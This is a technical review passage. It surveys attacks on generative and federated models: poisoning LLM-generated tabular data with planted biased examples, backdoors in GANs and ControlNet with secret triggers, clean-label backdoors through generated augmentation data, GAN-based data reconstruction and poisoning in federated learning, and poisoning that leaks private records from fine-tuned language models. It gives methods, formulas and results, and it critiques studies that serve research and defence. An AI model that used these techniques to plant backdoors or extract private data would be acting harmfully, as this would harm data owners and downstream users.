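*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each model was given 80 example rows and generated 5,000 new ones. In one test, the rows came from Compas, a dataset of American defendants used to predict who will reoffend. The attacker aimed to make the synthetic data link being African-American with reoffending.

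Besides setting those two columns, the attacker gave each planted row plausible values elsewhere, such as three to eight previous offences and no juvenile felonies. These values made the rows look realistic and meant that criminal record would explain less of the difference in reoffending.

Recasens and colleagues then trained a random forest on each synthetic dataset and tested it on real defendants. The table shows the percentage-point gap between African-American and other defendants in the share labelled as reoffenders. The F1 score measures how well the random forest predicted real outcomes.

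| Language model | Attacker's share of examples | Gap in synthetic data | Gap in predictions for real people | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0% | 13 | 12 | 0.59 |
| Granite-8B | 30% | 25 | 32 | 0.56 |
| Granite-8B | 60% | 33 | 29 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 19 | 5 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 38 | 27 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 43 | 35 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 14 | 23 | 0.54 |
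| Mixtral-8x7B | 30% | 25 | 27 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60% | 41 | 43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 0% | 51 | 34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-70B | 30% | 72 | 43 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-70B | 60% | 85 | 57 | 0.56 |

The F1 score barely changed, so a user who checked only predictive performance would not notice the attack. A random forest trained on real data had a 13-point gap between the groups and an F1 score of 0.62. Qwen-70B's data therefore exaggerated this gap even without an attacker.

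The attack's effect on the synthetic data is clearer than its effect on later predictions. In Recasens and colleagues' main results, the gap for the random forest trained on Granite-8B's data rises from 12 points without the attack to 29 with 60% planted examples, but in their separate comparison of classifiers it falls from 52 to 41. They do not explain the discrepancy.

This kind of attack can make the data look fairer. In a diabetes dataset, the attacker tried to link being aged 21 to 30 with having the disease. Older people had higher rates to begin with, so the planted examples narrowed the difference between the age groups, from 25 percentage points to 2 in the data Mistral-7B generated. An auditor who checked only whether both groups had similar rates would have seen an improvement, although the data had become less accurate.

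Recasens and colleagues call their attacker a worst case because it knows what the synthetic data are for, which label matters and which values are plausible in the other columns, though it cannot see the honest contributors' examples or the model's parameters. They left the study of attackers with partial knowledge to later work, but their simpler tests suggest that an attacker does not need detailed knowledge. When they changed only how often one group had a certain label, the models reproduced that pattern too, and did so more faithfully as the number of examples grew.

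The amount of control the attacker needs over the prompt is a more demanding assumption. The paper describes the attacker as controlling a small fraction of the prompt, but 30% of 80 examples is 24 rows and 60% is 48. One contributor among many would rarely supply that many unless they could also manipulate how the system selects examples from a database.

### Defending the prompt

Recasens and colleagues first tried to remove unusual examples with an isolation forest trained on real data. In the Compas test, where 60% of the examples were planted, it removed all 48 planted examples but also 15 of the 32 clean ones. On census data it removed 45 of the 48 planted examples, yet the bias among the remaining examples got worse. The filter also needs trustworthy real data, and people who have that may not need a language model to generate more.

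Another defence removes examples one at a time until both groups have nearly the same label rate. When 30% of the rows were planted, this reduced the gap in predictions between the groups from 32 points to 12 for Granite-8B's data, but only from 43 to 36 for Qwen-70B's. The planted rows that remain can still link the group to the label through other columns.

Recasens and colleagues also instructed the models to balance the labels between groups. Qwen-70B followed this instruction closely enough to cut the gap to 5 points, but its synthetic data became much less useful for prediction, with the F1 score dropping from 0.56 to 0.39.

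They tested conventional table generators, including a GAN and a diffusion model, only without planted examples, so their results do not show whether language models are more vulnerable than these generators.

### Insiders who spoil the data

The organisation that supplies synthetic data may want the data to be useless, for example if it is obliged to share them with a competitor. *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who owns the real data, runs the generator for the owner, or has broken into either one's systems. The recipient cannot see the real data, so it has nothing to compare the synthetic version with.

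They used three table generators: CTGAN, which is a GAN; TVAE, which compresses records and reconstructs them; and NFLOW, which transforms random noise through a series of reversible steps. The three datasets covered income, law students and bank loans. They published only averages over all generators and datasets, so the results don't show which generator was most vulnerable.

The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of three classifiers trained on the synthetic data and tested on real data. The last column gives the increase in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

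| Manipulation | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Increase in distance, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels flipped | −1.32 | −4.69 | −2.87 | 388 |
| 30% of labels flipped | −2.05 | −9.38 | −4.34 | 284 |
| 50% of labels flipped | −43.18 | −41.04 | −44.03 | 295 |
| Only top 10% of features kept | −2.03 | −11.75 | −8.89 | 2,927 |
| Only top 30% of features kept | −2.04 | −6.38 | −2.77 | 650 |
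| Only top 50% of features kept | −24.62 | −21.51 | −23.04 | 430 |
| Real data replaced with random values | −23.79 | −8.59 | −55.53 | 1,335 |
| Generator trained for 10 passes instead of 100 | −1.12 | −1.59 | −1.61 | 100 |
| Much simpler generator | −2.10 | −1.21 | −1.36 | 7 |
| Noise added to the output | −41.33 | −0.82 | −2.17 | 1,079 |
| Numbers in the output doubled | −18.17 | −1.17 | −1.64 | 856 |

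Liu and colleagues conclude that even small manipulations can do substantial damage, but their accuracy figures for label flipping do not support this. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by less than 5%, and flipping 30% reduced it by less than 10%. The collapse in accuracy at 50% is unsurprising, because flipping a random half of yes-or-no labels makes them random. A fall from 90% accuracy to 50% is a relative drop of 44%.

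The results for removing features are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues describe keeping only 10% of the features as the most harmful version, and it did produce the largest distance. But accuracy fell most when they kept 50%, which should have left the classifiers with more information, and they do not discuss this discrepancy.

The distance is therefore a poor guide to practical harm. Doubling every number increased the distance by 856% but hardly affected two of the three classifiers. Doubling would also be one of the easiest manipulations to notice, since a table of adults aged up to 180 looks wrong even without reference data. Flipped labels are harder to notice, but a recipient with even a small sample of real records could check for them by training a classifier on the synthetic data and testing it on the real records.

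Liu and colleagues recommend keeping records of where the data came from and auditing the generator's settings, but they did not test any defence.

### A secret input to a GAN

Training a large generator is expensive, so many organisations download one that someone else has trained. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) shows how an attacker can add a backdoor to a trained GAN and pass it on. The altered generator works normally on ordinary random noise but produces an output of the attacker's choice when it receives one secret noise vector.

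Let G be the original generator, G* the altered one, s the secret input and t the attacker's chosen output. The attacker retrains G* to minimise

E[‖G*(z) − G(z)‖²] + λ × ‖G*(s) − t‖²

The first term, averaged over ordinary noise z, keeps the altered generator's output close to the original's. The second makes the secret input produce t. The constant λ balances the two terms, and values from 1 to 100 all worked. The attacker does not need the original training data, because G provides the correct output for every ordinary input.

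Adding copies of t to the training data worked much worse. Rawat and colleagues found that copies had to make up at least 10% of the data to get a reasonable imitation of t, which made training unstable and the backdoor easier to notice.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker must control the generator's input or predict the random numbers the victim will use. For example, an attacker could publish example code with a fixed random seed and hope the victim runs it unchanged. Rawat and colleagues argue that a backdoor could do harm even if nobody triggers it, because a company that discovers its generator can produce illegal images may have to withdraw everything it built with the generator's output. They suggest that the hidden output could also be biased data or a real person's information, but they tested only images and audio.

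### Inspecting outputs and inspecting the model

A victim who generates many samples and looks for anything strange is unlikely to find the backdoor. In the main experiments, the secret input was a list of 100 random numbers. Even if the backdoor affected every input whose 100 numbers are all positive, a far larger region than one point, the chance of drawing such an input would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹, so a million samples would almost certainly reveal nothing.

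Rawat and colleagues tested this with a GAN that generates handwritten digits. The attacker's chosen output was a picture of a devil's face. The table shows the squared distance between the generator's output and that picture, so lower numbers mean a closer match. In the last column, the defender already knows the picture and uses the generator's gradients to search for an input that produces it.

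| Generator | With the secret input | Closest of a million samples | Closest found by gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 1,820.4 | 820.64 |
| Trained from scratch with a backdoor | 0.156 | 882.0 | 0.0983 |
| Retrained | 0.008 | 1,814.1 | 0.0021 |
| Retrained with extra neurons | 0.407 | 1,814.1 | 815.51 |

None of the million samples resembled the devil's face, even for the generator trained from scratch. Gradient search recovered the picture from two of the three backdoored generators. It failed against the third, in which the attacker had frozen the original network and added new neurons that worked separately from the old ones. But this separation left large blocks of zeros in the network's weights, which a defender can see by examining the model.

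The simplest backdoor is a rule that switches the model to a second generator when it receives a secret input. The rule leaves all other outputs unchanged, so someone who can only request samples has practically no chance of finding it. Defenders need white-box access to inspect the network's structure, where the rule is obvious.

Inspecting the model can also fail to reveal a backdoor. Rawat and colleagues added one to StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces, so that a secret input produced a stop sign. This took less than a day on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41 days to train StyleGAN from scratch. The attack enlarged the network by about 18%, but the new weights looked normal. The only way to find the hidden image seemed to be a gradient-based search, which requires some idea of what the image might be.

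A defender who finds no sign of tampering in a suspect generator can still briefly retrain it to reproduce its own ordinary outputs. Rawat and colleagues recommend this because neural networks tend to forget behaviour that training no longer reinforces.

### Backdoors in conditional diffusion

A GAN's user normally supplies only random noise, so an attacker may struggle to get a secret trigger into the system. Conditional generators accept other inputs. ControlNet, an add-on for image diffusion models, lets a user guide the output with a second image, such as a sketch-like map of edges or a human pose. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) hid the trigger in this guiding image.

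They poisoned some of 1,000 training images by placing a logo in the corner, recomputing the edge map and replacing the image to be generated with a pornographic or otherwise unsafe one. ControlNet learned to produce the unsafe image whenever the logo's edges appeared in the map. The main diffusion model was unchanged, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the backdoor. The table gives the success rate in percent for two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

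| Images | Version | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 1.5 | 91 | 100 | 89 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 2 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 1.5 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 2 | 98 | 74 | 92 |

Ten poisoned images were enough for a success rate of at least 90% in three of the four settings. Adding more poisoned images did not always raise the success rate, which suggests that chance had a large influence. Each test used only 100 images.

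The trigger was also fairly large, covering 10% of the image. It stopped working almost entirely when the user set ControlNet's influence below 40% of its normal strength.

Lapid and Dubin conclude that images made without the trigger are indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model. But they measured quality only for models trained on 1%, 5% or 10% poisoned data, with no clean model for comparison. They did not test any defences. Both work for DeepKeep and used its logo as the trigger.

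### Backdoors carried by generated training data

The attacks on GANs and ControlNet targeted the generator's own output, but an attacker can also use a generator to plant a backdoor in another model. Engineers who have few images often generate more to train a classifier, a practice known as data augmentation. If some generated images contain an invisible trigger, the classifier may learn to associate it with one class.

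*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, by Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes a clean-label attack of this kind, like Severi and colleagues' attack on traffic classifiers. The trigger appears only in images of the target class, which the attacker wants the classifier to choose.

Existing methods add the trigger to an image's pixels, but Xiang and colleagues found that this worked poorly on generated images. They attribute this to how recognisable the images remain, since a classifier that can still easily recognise a generated cat with the trigger added is less likely to learn the trigger. On a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, a clean classifier's average confidence in the correct class was 0.33 for natural images with a pixel trigger and 0.45 for generated ones. On a set of pet photographs the difference was only 0.01, so this explanation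 has limited support.

Xiang and colleagues instead add the trigger while Stable Diffusion is still generating the image. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation z of the image, and the attack changes it partway through the process:

z′ = (1 + w) × z + b

Before the attack, training adjusts w and b until a substitute classifier assigns the resulting images to the target class. The remaining denoising steps then make the change harder to see. The attack lowered the clean classifier's confidence in generated images from 0.45 to 0.38 on the ImageNet photographs and from 0.30 to 0.23 on the pets.

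Xiang and colleagues report that their method increased the attack success rate by 46.43% on average, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, and that it withstood current defences. Their substitute had the same architecture as the victim's classifier, but an outside attacker would have to guess that architecture.

A corrupted traffic generator could in principle plant a backdoor in an intrusion detector in the same way, but the attacker would need a trigger that survives in real packets and in the features the flow meter calculates from them. A small change to an image's compressed representation does not have to meet either condition.

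## A GAN inside federated learning

Federated learning keeps each participant's records on their own computer, but every participant receives the shared model, and a dishonest one can use it as the discriminator in a GAN. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, trained a generator against the shared model and recovered recognisable digits and faces that only another participant held. They concluded that federated learning was "fundamentally broken" as a way to protect training data. Later experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the attack recovers a typical member of a class, has worked mainly on simple images, and requires the attacker to have a spare class in the model. The attacker can also use the generated samples to poison the model.

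### How a participant attacks another

Hitaj and colleagues attacked an early form of collaborative learning in which participants take turns. Each downloads parameters from a central server, trains on local data and uploads some or all of the changes. The participants agree in advance on the model's structure and its list of classes. The attacker is an ordinary participant and does not control the server.

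Suppose the victim holds images of handwritten 3s and 1s. The attacker holds only 1s and wants to know what the victim's 3s look like. The attacker also claims a further class, c, for which they have no real images. On each turn, the attacker takes four steps:

1. They download the latest shared model and make a private copy.
2. They train a generator to produce images that the copy classifies as 3s.
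3. They label the generated images as class c and add them to their own training data.
4. They train the shared model on these data and upload the changes.

The copied model serves as the discriminator. It gives each image x a probability D₃(x) of being a 3, and training adjusts the generator G to raise the average of log D₃(G(z)) over random noise z. The attacker never sees a real 3. Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's description.

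The false label makes the shared model learn more detail about the victim's 3s. The victim trains the model on real 3s and the attacker trains it on imitations labelled c, so the victim is in effect helping to train the discriminator of the attacker's GAN. To separate the two classes, the model has to learn whatever still distinguishes the real 3s, and the generator uses those details on the attacker's next turn.

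### Digits and faces

In the first experiments, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9, plus an eleventh class for the imitations. The generator produced recognisable copies of the victim's digits even when both participants uploaded and downloaded only 10% of the parameters. It began to produce good images once the shared model's accuracy reached 80%. Without the false label, the images were less clear.

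The second dataset contained 400 photographs of faces, ten of each of 40 people. In one test, 40 honest participants each held the photographs of a different person, and the attacker had no data. The generator still produced a likeness of the targeted person.

Hitaj and colleagues presented these results as pictures for readers to judge by eye and gave no success rates, so it is hard to say how often the attack fails. Some of the faces were noisy, which they attribute to the small dataset and the shared model's low accuracy.

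### Why protecting single records was not enough

Participants can add noise to their uploads to satisfy differential privacy. The guarantee proposed for this system covered single records, so it limited how much adding or removing one photograph could change the uploads. But the attacker wants to know what Alice looks like, and all ten of her photographs show that.

Removing ten records means applying the differential privacy inequality ten times, which turns the factor e^ε into e^(10ε). If ε = 1 for one photograph, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10, which protects very little. Differential privacy for individual photographs can therefore hide whether a particular photograph was in the data while the model still learns Alice's face.

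The experiment is weaker evidence than this argument. The attack worked with ε set to 10 or 100 for each uploaded parameter, and these budgets add up. A participant who uploads 1,000 parameters at ε = 10 has a total ε of 10,000, which guarantees practically no privacy. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that the values were very large. At ε = 0.01 per parameter, the attack failed, but the shared model also failed to learn. They argue, without having tested it, that better methods, which can bring the total down to a single digit, would not help because the attack needs only an accurate model.

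User-level differential privacy would help. It requires that removing everything one participant contributed, such as the data from Alice's phone, make little difference to the model. Hitaj and colleagues agreed in 2017 that this would stop their attack, but they did not see how to build such a system. A method for protecting whole participants had appeared by 2018, when *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* by Wang, Song and colleagues cited it.

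In the face experiment, a small user-level ε would stop the attack by stopping the model from learning Alice's face. If only her phone holds her photographs, a model that recognises her has to differ a lot from one trained without her phone, and the guarantee doesn't allow that difference. The guarantee suits tasks in which many people hold similar data, such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard.

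### What a typical member of a class reveals

The generator learns what the model associates with a class and does not retrieve a stored record. The privacy loss therefore depends on whose data the class contains. A typical image from a class of one person's photographs looks like that person, but a typical handwritten 3 reveals nothing about anyone if thousands of people wrote the 3s.

Hitaj and colleagues discuss several cases in between. If a victim holds ordinary medical records, the generator will produce invented patients, and the attacker may learn nothing of interest. If all the records come from cancer patients, the invented patients will have cancer, which may reveal the kind of records the victim holds. A generator trained against a speech model might produce only babble, but it could reveal the speaker's language or sex.

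The attack can also reveal what an obscure label means. Hitaj and colleagues trained a GAN on about 6,000 pictures of horses and point out that an attacker would be able to tell from its output that a class called "jj3h221f" contained animals, probably horses. That could matter to a company with a secret product, but it doesn't identify any individual picture.

### When the server is dishonest

Wang and colleagues designed mGAN-AI to target one participant even when several hold the same classes. The attack runs on the server because the server receives each participant's update separately, while an ordinary participant sees only the combined model.

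Its discriminator copies the shared model's structure but has three kinds of output. It estimates whether an image is real, gives the image's class, and estimates whether the image came from the victim or someone else. At the start of each round, the server sets the discriminator to the shared model plus the victim's latest update, so that it matches the model the victim trained on their own data.

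To train the output that identifies the victim, the server needs examples from each participant, which it does not have. It makes substitutes by searching for images X that would have produced the update u it received:

minimise ‖u − u(X)‖ + λ × TV(X)

Here u(X) is the update that training on X would cause. TV(X) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term favours smooth images over noise, and λ sets its weight. The server also needs some real images, and Wang and colleagues suggest using the test set it already uses to check the shared model.

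The attack was tested with ten participants. In one experiment the victim's digits were rotated, and the generator produced rotated digits. In another, the victim's photographs showed people wearing glasses, while other participants held photographs of some of the same people without them. The generated faces wore glasses. The attack therefore recovered features specific to the victim's data, not just a typical member of the class.

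The server can attack more aggressively by sending the victim a separate model that nobody else trains. Wang and colleagues compared both versions with the 2017 attack in a test with 20 participants. They used the inception score, which uses a classifier to rate how clear and varied images are. The quiet version scored 1.42, the aggressive version 1.61 and the 2017 attack 1.18. The victim's real photographs scored 1.55, lower than the aggressive version's images, so the score does not measure resemblance to the victim.

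In this comparison, the 2017 attack produced no recognisable faces. Averaging the updates dilutes the attacker's false label, whereas the system attacked in 2017 let participants update the model in turn. The 2017 attack also made the shared model's accuracy drop and fluctuate between rounds, which the other participants might notice.

Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server read only the sum of many updates, would block mGAN-AI as described. Wang and colleagues assumed that nobody was using it. It does not block the 2017 attack, which works from the combined model.

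### Anti-GAN

A participant can also protect their images before training on them. Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed Anti-GAN, in which the potential victim trains a GAN of their own. Its generator produces images that look scrambled to a person but keep low-level features useful to a classifier. The participant then mixes each real image x with a generated image x′ of the same class:

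x̂ = μ × x + (1 − μ) × x′

The shared model trains only on the mixtures, so an attacker's GAN should learn to produce mixtures. A larger μ keeps more of the real image, which improves accuracy but weakens the protection.

Zhang and Luo removed each part of the defence in turn and measured the relative loss of accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with μ = 0.5.

| Version | Loss of accuracy, % |
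|---|---|
| Full defence | 5 |
| No scrambling | 4.1 |
| No preservation of classifier features | 11 |
| No mixing with real images | 22.4 |

Without scrambling, the model was slightly more accurate, but the attacker recovered clear digits. The attacker recovered nothing useful when mixing was removed instead, but the loss of accuracy was more than four times as large.

They tested the defence against an attacker who trained a GAN directly on the protected images, rather than against the 2017 attack, which they found needed careful tuning and timing. This was a harder test because the attacker did not have to go through the shared model. The attacker still recovered some recognisable digits from MNIST, but little from CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

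Zhang and Luo compare x′ to a cryptographic mask that the participant uses only once. The comparison is loose because at μ = 0.6 each mixture still contains 60% of the real image's pixel values. Anti-GAN makes reconstruction harder but gives no guarantee like that of differential privacy.

### Tests under more realistic conditions

*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) tested nine attacks in a system where participants train on many batches of data before reporting back. The 2017 attack was the only one carried out by a participant.

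With ten participants, the attack's generator produced clearly recognisable 3s from MNIST after three rounds. With 100 participants, the images were much worse but still recognisable as 3s. On CIFAR-10, the generator failed to produce recognisable images in 30 rounds. Zhu and colleagues had not tuned the attack for CIFAR-10's photographs, so a more careful attacker might do better.

Digits are much easier to generate than faces, which may explain why the attack succeeded on digits when Wang and colleagues' attempt on faces failed, although both used averaging. Hitaj and colleagues had obtained digits even without the false label. Dilution may therefore only blur the MNIST images but make the attack on faces fail completely. Wang and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison, because the 2017 attack was the baseline for their own.

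Zhu and colleagues nevertheless call the attack unrealistic, because it needs an extra output in the shared model and a participant cannot change the model's structure. This objection is strong when the server fixes the classes, but weaker when participants propose their own, as in a face-recognition system where each new user adds a person. An attacker could then claim a class without arousing suspicion.

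The other eight attacks assume a dishonest server. Most recovered nothing recognisable once participants trained on many batches. The most successful, Robbing the Fed, recovered clear images but required extra layers at the front of the model. With those layers, the network failed to learn its task, while the same network without them reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

One of the eight, called GGL, shows how a generator can make a leak look worse than it is. It searches for an input to an already trained GAN whose output would account for the victim's update. Zhu and colleagues obtained better images when each participant had more data, although this should have made the victim's individual images harder to recover. The attack failed when they replaced the trained generator with an untrained one, because the convincing images had come mostly from the generator's earlier training, not from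 the victim.

They left out mGAN-AI, which they classed as membership inference although it reconstructs images. There is therefore no comparable test of its results on rotated digits and glasses.

### Generating poison for the shared model

An attacker who can imitate other participants' data can also use the imitations to change what the shared model does. To make it misread 3s as 8s, for example, an attacker needs pictures of 3s to mislabel. *Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* (2019) describes an attacker without such pictures. The attacker first behaves honestly while training a GAN against the shared model, then mislabels the GAN's output, trains on it and sends the server an enlarged update. The resulting model was more than 80% accurate on both its main task and the attacker's.

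The enlargement compensates for averaging. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, show how far one participant could take it. With m participants of equal weight, the server changes each parameter θ to

θ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ) / m

where each δ is one participant's update. An attacker who wants the result to be T sends m × (T − θ) minus the sum of everybody else's updates. They cannot see those updates, but late in training these are small and change little between rounds, so the attacker can estimate them.

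Suppose there are 100 participants, and an attacker wants to change a parameter from 2.0 to 2.5. If the honest updates add up to 0.2, the attacker must send 100 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 49.8, while the average honest update is about 0.002. A server that checks the size of updates would detect this immediately. More careful attackers keep their updates close to the honest ones in size and accuracy, which weakens the attack.

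*PoisonGAN* (2021) develops the same idea into a general method. Its generator uses each new version of the shared model to improve its imitations, which the attacker then uses to flip labels or plant a backdoor. Both attacks were effective in a prototype. *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024) describes VagueGAN, which produces plausible but deliberately noisy data, and proposes a defence that checks participants' models for the consistency typical of GAN output. Two later attacks are *PoiCGAN* (2026), which alters features and labels together, and *PCDM* (2026), which uses a diffusion model.

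Defending against poisoning can conflict with protecting privacy. A server that can read each client's update can look for suspicious ones, but it can also use mGAN-AI to attack clients' privacy. Secure aggregation prevents both by hiding individual updates from the server. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider achieving security and privacy together an open problem.

### When in training the poison matters

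Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, varied the timing of three attacks on models that classify MNIST digits. A quarter of the participants were malicious, and they attacked in all ten rounds, in the middle 30% of rounds or in the last 30%. In the GAN attack, each participant held seven of the ten digits, and the malicious ones generated the missing three and mislabelled them. For four of the eight models, the table shows the percentage of test images that the shared model classified correctly under this attack and under one that shifted the labels of real images.

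| Model | No attack | GAN: all rounds | GAN: middle | GAN: last | Labels: all rounds | Labels: middle | Labels: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.83 | 86.61 | 86.86 | 86.67 | 61.87 | 85.29 | 74.46 |
| Convolutional network | 94.49 | 91.73 | 90.78 | 91.18 | 88.05 | 93.91 | 75.56 |
| Random forest | 77.70 | 55.11 | 58.34 | 61.05 | 72.40 | 70.13 | 65.73 |
| XGBoost | 85.25 | 83.25 | 71.07 | 62.51 | 79.75 | 84.36 | 74.02 |

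Mapakshi and colleagues conclude that late attacks do more harm and that models can recover from earlier ones. Their label-shifting results fit this conclusion well. An attack in the middle of training lowered the convolutional network's score by less than one point, because honest updates in later rounds repaired the damage, while a late attack lowered it by almost 19. However, the study did not test an attack confined to the first rounds.

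The GAN attack does not follow the pattern. It hardly affected the neural networks, whatever its timing, and it harmed the random forest least when it came late. XGBoost lost far more accuracy when the attack came only in the last rounds than when it ran throughout, which is odd because an attack in all rounds includes the last ones.

Some of the accuracy lost by the tree-based models may be due to how the data were divided rather than to the poison. The no-attack figures are the same for every type of attack, so they may come from participants who held all ten digits. If so, the three missing digits account for part of the drop. Removing participants whose models looked unusual also barely helped the random forest, as one would expect if the poison was not the main problem.

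### Federated intrusion detectors

*Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021) describes an attack by Nguyen and co-authors on a federated intrusion detector for internet-connected devices. The attacker adds small amounts of malicious traffic to the training data and gradually builds a backdoor.

In Severi and colleagues' attack, the attacker had to get traffic into the recordings of the company being targeted. In a federated system, an attacker can poison one participant's recordings, and the averaged model spreads the effect to networks the attacker has never accessed.

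Nguyen and co-authors' attacker doesn't need a GAN, since anyone who controls an infected device can produce real malicious traffic. A GAN would be more useful to an attacker who wants to imitate traffic that only another participant has, but it would probably reveal little about that participant. A detector's classes are usually "harmless" and a few types of attack, which all participants share, so a typical member of a class would be an ordinary flow record that could have come from any participant.

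## Poisoning that makes a model reveal private records

The GAN attack on federated learning recovers a typical member of a class. An attacker who poisons the training data can instead learn about one person's record, even if they only see the finished model's answers. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added eight mislabelled copies of an image to a training set of about 25,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker's chance of recognising that the original image was in the training data rose from 7% to 59%. Later attackers poisoned a pre-trained model, or used poisoning to extract secrets they had never seen. Differential privacy limits all of these attacks, but only if ε is small.

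### Why mislabelled copies work

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a photograph x was in the training data. They have to distinguish a model trained with x from one trained without it, and adding copies of x with a wrong label makes this easier. The copies make both models learn the wrong answer, but if the real photograph is also in the data, its correct label partly counteracts them, and the attacker can measure the difference. Correctly labelled copies would make the models harder to tell apart, because both would be confident about the label.

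A nearest-neighbour classifier shows this most clearly. Suppose it takes a majority vote among the five training examples most similar to its input. To find out whether a record x was in the training data, the attacker adds two copies of x with the correct label, two with a wrong label, and a slightly altered copy that also has the wrong label. If x was not in the original data, these five examples vote and the wrong label wins 3–2. If x was there, it displaces the altered copy and the correct label wins 3–2. The attacker can therefore learn with certainty, from a single query, whether x was in the data.

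Neural networks rarely give such a clean result, so Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained 128 models, each on a random half of the photographs. They picked 250 targets at random and added 1 to 16 copies of each, giving all copies of a target the same wrong label. Each model took a turn as the victim, with the other 127 as shadow models, which the attacker uses to learn how a model behaves with and without the target. For each target, the attacker fits one bell curve to the results of the shadow models that trained on it and another to the rest, then checks which curve better fits the victim's result.

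For one photograph of a ship, models that had trained on it had between 99.99% and 100% confidence in the correct label, and models that had not had between 99.98% and 100%. Adding 16 mislabelled copies to the training data changed these ranges to 0.4% to 28.5% and 0% to 2.4%, respectively, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on the correctly labelled original.

The table gives the true-positive rate (the share of real members that the attacker identifies) at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the last row, the attacker infers a person's sex from a model that predicts income, and a true positive is a woman correctly identified as female.

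| Target | Poison | Without poison, % | With poison, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 copies of each | 7 | 59 |
| The 5% of CIFAR-10 hardest to identify | 4 copies of each | 0.1 | 43 |
| All of another party's CIFAR-10 photographs | Half of the training data | 9 | 16 |
| Sex in census records | 16 copies of each | 1 | 30 |

Tramèr and colleagues describe the overall gain as one to two orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10 the true-positive rate rose about eightfold, slightly below that range. The gain looks larger when measured by false positives. For an attacker who must find half of the members, the false-positive rate fell from 24% to 0.05%, a factor of 480.

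Poisoning made little difference for the 5% of photographs that were easiest to identify, because the attack already found 73% of them without it. These were mostly unusual images, some mislabelled in the original dataset. An attacker who poisons the data can remove some of the protection that people with ordinary records could previously expect from resembling everyone else.

In the third row, the attacker supplies half of the training data and gives every image the same label. This could happen if two hospitals train a model together using secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the final result. A dishonest hospital could follow the protocol exactly and still increase the leak by supplying bad data.

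The targeted attack requires knowing the target, though a similar-looking image works almost as well. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the poison, so a defender who searched for identical images with conflicting labels might find it. Poisoning 250 targets at once also lowered the models' accuracy from 92% to 88%.

They adapted the attack to language models, whose training data has no labels to falsify. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, plus a passage followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the passage and ranked all million possible numbers by the model's confidence in each, minus the average confidence of shadow models. The subtraction was needed because any language model assigns a higher probability to 123456 than to 418463.

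Adding 64 copies of the passage before the secret, each followed by zeros, to the training data made the model confident in a wrong continuation and cut the number of guesses needed to about a third. If the attacker could also choose the passage, for example by making the secret follow computer code, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. The poison helped only when the attacker knew at least about eight tokens immediately before the secret.

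### Tampered pre-trained models

Many developers download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own data. Because they may check that data carefully enough to remove mislabelled copies, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, poison the pre-trained model instead. The victim then fine-tunes it on clean private data and lets others query the result.

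The attacker starts with a list of records that the victim might hold. For image models, the attacker trains the model to do badly on these records while preserving its performance on others. When the victim fine-tunes the model, it improves most on the listed records that are in the victim's data. This worked less well for language models, so Wen and colleagues instead made the model memorise the whole list. Fine-tuning then reinforces the records in the victim's data, and the model gradually forgets the rest of the list.

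The table shows the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. CLIP is a model that links images and text, GPT-Neo is a small language model, and ClinicalBERT is a language model for medical notes.

| Model | Private data | Clean model, % | Tampered model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 18.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-Neo | Invented names and addresses | 24.2 | 96.3 |
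| GPT-Neo | ai4Privacy (personal details) | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| ClinicalBERT | Hospital notes with invented patients | 2.4 | 93.3 |

In the GPT-Neo tests, each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes the records easier to memorise. The tampering also exposed records the attacker had not listed. On ai4Privacy, the attack identified 66.4% of these.

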